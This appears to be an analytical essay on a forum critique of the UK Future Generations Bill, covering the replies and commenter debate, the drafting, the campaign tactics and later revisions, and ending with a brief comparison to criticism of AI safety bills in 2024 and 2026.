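Larks and Myers preferred to work on one sector at a time. They quoted Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, whose first impression was that a longtermist review would add little in most policy areas. Wiblin suggested concentrating on the few where it makes a real difference, such as science, war and some kinds of infrastructure. Larks and Myers themselves suggested, among other things, making polluters pay the long-term costs of pollution and tying civil servants' promotions to improvements in their policy area. Hilton liked this part of the post and said staff of the parliamentary group for future generations had taken a similar approach since August 2021. But Hilton did not want to give up on general ways of representing future people.

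Larks and Myers based part of their argument for sector reform on interest rates. They wrote that real (after-inflation) risk-free rates were negative, which gave investors a strong reason to look far ahead. At a real rate of −1%, £100 in 30 years' time is worth £135 today, so slow-paying investments such as railways and power stations look attractive. In their view, governments only had to make people pay for the pollution and catastrophic risks they caused, and investors would do much of the long-term thinking themselves.

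This was in March 2022, before most of that year's steep rise in interest rates. At a real rate of 2%, the same £100 is worth only £55. Higher rates weaken the claim that markets had already solved half of the problem, but they don't affect the case for charging polluters.

### The three lines of defence

Larks and Myers recommended a model for extreme risks from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The think tank proposed eight risk units, a central office with a chief risk officer, and an independent national institute. Banks and other large organisations use a similar model. Hilton, who had written that part of the think tank's paper, strongly agreed with the recommendation.

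A commenter, Mauricio, pointed out that many of the post's criticisms seemed to apply to this proposal too. Institutions that deal broadly with extreme risks also aren't specific to one sector, and they could also have vague duties, drift from their purpose or fall under the influence of outside interests. Myers accepted that any institution can drift, but replied that people can define extreme risks more precisely than wellbeing, so outsiders such as paid forecasters, prediction markets or red teams could check the institution's work. Mauricio asked how this would help if officials and voters did not care about the risks. Myers answered that publishing the outsiders' assessments would create pressure to improve, and that the government could also reward staff for doing well in them.

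Judging forecasters by their track records works for some risks, such as disease outbreaks or cyber attacks, which happen often. But nobody will live long enough to check an estimate that an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. For the rarest risks, outsiders would have to test something more visible, such as whether a department has the stockpiles it claims to have.

Tyler John and William MacAskill had recommended four reforms, which Harris describes in *Summary*. One was posterity impact statements, which resemble the Bill's future generations impact assessments. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel criticised their proposals in an essay, and Larks commented in a later forum discussion that the essay made many of the same arguments as the post. Patel wanted a single agency, rather than the courts, to enforce the statements, so that the government could dismiss the agency's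 head if its judgements were unreasonable.

One reader drew from this a broader distinction between wide duties, which make every department check its plans against some standard, and focused agencies, which have a narrow job and try to get something done. The reader put the Bill's impact assessments in the first group, but thought wide rules can work well when they are specific, like a requirement to install smoke alarms. Patel agreed, but added that clear rules can fail too. Building height limits are clear, yet Patel thought they cost American cities billions because small groups of activists have captured the bodies responsible. A named chief risk officer would therefore make it easier to see who was to blame for a failure, but would not remove the danger of capture that Mauricio raised.

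Britain now has something like the first two lines. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) says that a lead department owns each risk, while the COBR Directorate, formed in 2025, is responsible for the whole system. In its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government (2025) also describes internal plans for each catastrophic risk, which divide the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department. Expert panels with independent chairs review the risk assessments, but they are at most a partial third line, since a panel can approve an estimate of a risk without checking whether anyone is ready for it.

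The government has introduced five Chief Resilience Officers, who work at local level. The Cabinet Office does not mention a national chief risk officer in its description of who is responsible for what, though one may still exist. The COBR Directorate works for ministers, whereas Larks and Myers wanted an officer who reported to Parliament.

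## How the authors criticised a proposal from their own side

Hilton and Belfield, who publicly supported the Bill, could answer the post in detail because they had already read it. They were among ten people whom Larks and Myers thanked for comments on earlier drafts. The post went up at 18:12 on 9 March 2022, and Hilton published a point-by-point reply at 23:46 that evening. The reply appeared just below the post and received 127 points from forum readers, compared with 126 for the post.

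Larks and Myers said they "enthusiastically endorse" the goal of making government look further ahead, and that they intended "no criticism whatsoever of any individual or group actions". Their reading of the bill is most reliable on the four provisions they quoted at length: the future generations principle, the national conversation, the risk report and preventative spending. Elsewhere they seem to have worked from a more general impression of the 44-clause bill, and they missed the rules on appointments and conflicts of interest that would have given the Commission some protection from capture.

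Larks and Myers also commented on the bill's supporters as well as its text. They wrote that the movement might look naive "to the extent that supporters have exaggerated the size and fervour of support", but named nobody and gave no example. Hilton agreed that exaggeration would be bad, but knew of no one doing it and did not know what the remark referred to.

### From "most" to "many"

In a draft, Larks and Myers wrote that the base rate (how often similar attempts have turned out a certain way) was that "most efforts to improve governance have ended in failure or worse". During the review, Hilton argued that if the British government works better today than it did 10, 50 or 100 years ago, it seems false that most attempts to improve things do more harm than good. Larks and Myers changed the wording to "many efforts to improve policy in the last 50 years" before publishing. Hilton's public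 reply still criticised the old wording until Myers pointed out the mistake and Hilton corrected it.

Hilton's argument is weaker than it looks. A reform can fail by achieving nothing, which does no harm. A few large successes can also outweigh many small failures. If 60 reforms each make government worse by one unit and 40 each make it better by three, most reforms have done harm, but government is still 60 units better off. However, Larks and Myers had not counted any reforms, so they were right to drop "most".

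Khorton, a civil servant who works on legislation, asked whether "many" in the new wording meant more than half. Myers replied that he had chosen the word to avoid implying that, and that the true share might be "very substantially less". Another commenter, MathiasKB, objected that it would be just as accurate to say that many efforts had succeeded and conclude the opposite.

MathiasKB was right that the word "many" is uninformative here. If 300 out of 1,000 reforms fail, many have failed and many more have succeeded, so readers cannot tell from it how likely the next one is to fail. Myers accepted that the alternative sentence would also have been true. He defended his own as a warning to people outside government who assume that policies generally do what their makers intend. He also said he had first assumed a failure rate below half, but changed his view after studying the Bill's language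 and theory of change. His pessimism therefore came from the Bill itself, and the sentence about past reforms added very little.

### Judging a campaign device as a law

Hilton's biggest complaint was that Larks and Myers had judged the Bill as a law when its main purpose was to start a debate and attract support. As far as Hilton knew, private member's bills from the Lords only became law if they got through the Commons unopposed and without debate, as one on female genital mutilation did in 2019. This Bill was extremely unlikely to do that.

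Hilton thought the drafting should be judged leniently. In government, Hilton had worked on a piece of secondary legislation that took about six months and involved several lawyers and a range of technical experts. Bird's campaign staff had perhaps an hour or two of help from parliamentary officials. They had also made the Bill long on purpose. Hilton called it a "shopping list of ideas" and thought that including so many made it worse but more popular, because politicians like to support a bill that contains their own idea, even alongside others. Hilton would have preferred a short, tightly drafted bill but was not sure the tactic was wrong. It seemed to have worked, as Hilton counted more than 70 MPs and more than 40 peers in support, along with 266 media pieces.

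Readers could have taken this to mean that Hilton thought the Bill harmful and supported it only for the publicity. Hilton added a note to rule that out, saying that the Bill could be better drafted but was "still a net good". The campaign explains the clumsy drafting, but it is no reason to think the Bill would make a good law. For that, Hilton relied on the argument about long-term planning.

Myers agreed that the Bill had almost no chance of passing, and said he had not meant to criticise it as a campaign device. But he thought its contents mattered because someone could still use it as the basis for a later bill. He also wanted to know which parts had won support, since the workable measures might be less popular than the harmful ones. He was less sure whether the campaign itself did harm, but thought that having no Bill might have been better. He worried that the Bill could create "unhelpful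 Schelling points for damaging ideas". A Schelling point is an option that people converge on because it stands out, even if nobody has shown it is the best.

Bird's staff had borrowed from the Welsh law and other bills, so bad clauses can spread this way. Ministers also borrow from private member's bills. Myers had helped design one, and he said a Secretary of State had been keen to "steal all of the ideas" in it.

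The support figures don't show what people were supporting, which was Myers' question. If, for example, 40 MPs backed the Bill for its risk report and 30 for its court powers, the campaign could truthfully claim 70 supporters, although most of them had not backed it for the court powers. It is also unclear which version the MPs had backed. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD) mentions the support of over 70 MPs in the same sentence as the January 2020 version, which still had the duty on companies.

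### Partisanship, reputation and the echo chamber

Larks and Myers thought the Bill was "relatively partisan" and had missed a chance to win cross-party support. Many party leaders, including Boris Johnson, had signed a pledge on future generations promoted by Bird's organisation. Yet the Bill had not attracted influential supporters on the right, and a later Conservative government might repeal it. Larks and Myers added that some of its supporters seemed to be relying on a future Labour government, which might be many years away. Labour took office in July 2024, a little over two years later.

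Belfield presumed that the remark about Labour referred to his comments on the draft, and said it misrepresented him. He thought both parties could and should support the Bill, but that Labour was slightly more likely to pass it, mainly because most Welsh MPs were Labour. The Bill's sponsor in the Commons was a Conservative, and Big Issue's *Future Generations Bill passes final stage in House of Lords* shows Bird with Conservative, Labour and Green MPs.

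"Relatively partisan" is therefore a poor description of the people behind the Bill. Larks and Myers had a better case that the Bill did not appeal enough to the right. Hilton slightly agreed, and thought the campaign could have done more to engage the libertarian right. But he said this was harder than it sounds, because the right-wing politicians Bird's team consulted tended to suggest additions rather than cuts. Myers thought a Conservative government would support the Bill only after drastic revision.

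The evidence on reputation is thinner. Larks and Myers feared, based on conversations with unnamed people in government, that a badly designed bill would make effective altruists look ignorant about policy. Hilton called this "an odd critique" of a bill that effective altruists did not lead, and knew of only one hostile tweet linking the movement to the bill. Both accounts could be true, since officials who think less of a movement may say so only in private. Nathan Young, another commenter, sympathised with both sides but thought supporters could have avoided much of this trouble by saying publicly that the Bill was a first draft and a rallying point, with some effective altruist involvement.

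Larks and Myers also joked that effective altruists were "not quite so enamored with making more quangos" as they might have appeared. Hilton pointed out that the post contained no argument against quangos, and that the three lines of defence would need more quangos. Myers explained that the line was meant to lighten a very long piece, and apologised if it was a poor choice.

Larks and Myers complained of an echo chamber, saying that nobody had written a forum post about what the Bill should contain, although the text was public and secrecy served no purpose. Hilton replied that there had been broad consultation across political and policy groups, including some effective altruist organisations. Hilton also doubted that Bird's office would have agreed to post on the forum, and thought a post might have tied the Bill more closely to effective altruism.

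The discussion under the post is some evidence for Larks and Myers on this point. Within a few days, it had produced the first published account of the Bill's theory of change, and a supporter had admitted that the Bill needed a review date and could do without the courts. An earlier discussion could have raised these points while the drafters were still choosing what to include. Still, a version of the Bill had been public for more than two years, and any forum member could have started that discussion.

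Young also set up an online vote in which people could agree or disagree with short statements about the Bill, and software grouped the voters by their answers. Charles He interpreted the results and described two of the groups. One wanted longtermist ideas to play a larger part in public life but did not support this Bill, and the other did not want government broadly involved in longtermism. Charles He also warned that the groups might not be real, because small changes to the questions or the method could produce different ones. The vote is weak evidence of what forum members thought, and even weaker evidence of what other people thought.

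### Measured against a guide to good criticism

Twelve weeks after the post, Lizka and finm (2022), in *Resource for criticisms and red teaming*, advised entrants to the forum's criticism contest to choose a real and important target, make their reasoning easy to check, suggest improvements, take account of existing responses and concentrate on a few arguments. They also encouraged critics to contact an organisation before publishing a critical evaluation of it. Larks and Myers could not have read this advice before writing, but it is a useful standard for judging their method.

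Larks and Myers did well to contact the people they disagreed with. They also criticised an actual bill and suggested other approaches, although they offered no replacement wording for the clauses they disliked. Khorton found the criticism clear but the conclusion disappointing, because research on improving the civil service and politics already gets a lot of attention. Myers admitted that he and Larks had no developed proposals for new lines of work.

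The post's main weakness is its lack of focus. It raises objections under nine headings, from existential risk to the movement's image, and gives the weak objections almost as much prominence as the strong. This made it easy for Hilton to agree with several points and still say that none affected the core of the Bill. A shorter post on the court powers, the "without compromising" test and the theory of change would have been harder to answer in that way.

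The reasoning is easy to check where Larks and Myers quote the Bill, but not where they rely on confidential examples or unnamed officials. They also gave no probabilities. They wrote of a "substantial risk" that the Bill could damage the welfare of future generations, and Hilton replied that the Bill was a net good. Both could be right if, for example, the Bill had a 25% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 75% chance of doing 50 units of good. The risk would be substantial, but the expected result would be a gain of 12.5 units. Even with rough estimates, readers could have told whether the two sides disagreed about the chance of harm, the size of the benefits or only the choice of words.

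Larks and Myers could also have made more use of what Hilton knew. Before they published, Hilton offered to write out the Bill's theory of change for them, but they still claimed that it had no plausible one. Their reasons are unknown. They could fairly have said that a campaign more than two years old should have published its own reasoning by then. But if they had accepted the offer, they could have quoted Hilton's five steps and explained which ones they rejected, as Myers later did in the comments. Peter Slattery, a commenter, suggested that people who propose significant new initiatives should generally share a short theory of change at the outset, though he worried that this could put people off doing useful things.

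The timing was worse. Larks and Myers wrote that effective altruists' influence was probably highest "during the drafting", but they published 33 days after the Lords had passed the Bill and almost ten months after Bird had introduced that version. Peers had already given up their chance to amend it in committee. The Commons could still have changed the Bill in theory, but few people expected it to get that far. The post was more likely to affect the next version than the current one.

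### What changed afterwards

That next version came four months later and shows no sign of the post's influence. The text that UK Parliament published on 8 July 2022 keeps the 2021 wording in every provision that Larks and Myers quoted, and in those on impact assessments and the courts. It still has no date for a review. The year in the Bill's title is now 2022, but clause 19 still refers to the "Wellbeing of Future Generations Act 2021". Clause 9 still relies on the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, which Parliament had repealed in March 2022.

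These leftovers suggest that Bird's office reintroduced the old text with hardly any editing, but they do not show whether anyone there had read the post. Bird may have rejected the criticism or wanted to keep the ideas that had attracted supporters. Either way, Myers' worry about later bills was reasonable, because the draft he criticised became the template for the next one.

The post had a clearer effect on the discussion itself. Hilton still supported the Bill but, after reading an essay on vetocracy linked in the post, wrote that people working on broad reforms for future generations, "including myself", could do more to recognise the costs to others. Myers learned that supporters shared more of his doubts than he had expected, and he and Hilton agreed to look for better ideas together.

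### Two AI bills

AI safety advocates have also criticised bills from their own side. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published a model bill, a draft for legislators to take up. The AI commentator Mowshowitz examined it in *RTFB* while it was still a proposal.

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, feared the draft would prevent stronger regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill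 Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected to offering it as a "template or anchor". Myers had a similar worry about Bird's Bill.

Within four days of the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. These critics were much harsher than Larks and Myers, but they had better timing, because Anthropic was still discussing its text with legislators. Mowshowitz thought the company was addressing specific concerns without acknowledging the central problem.
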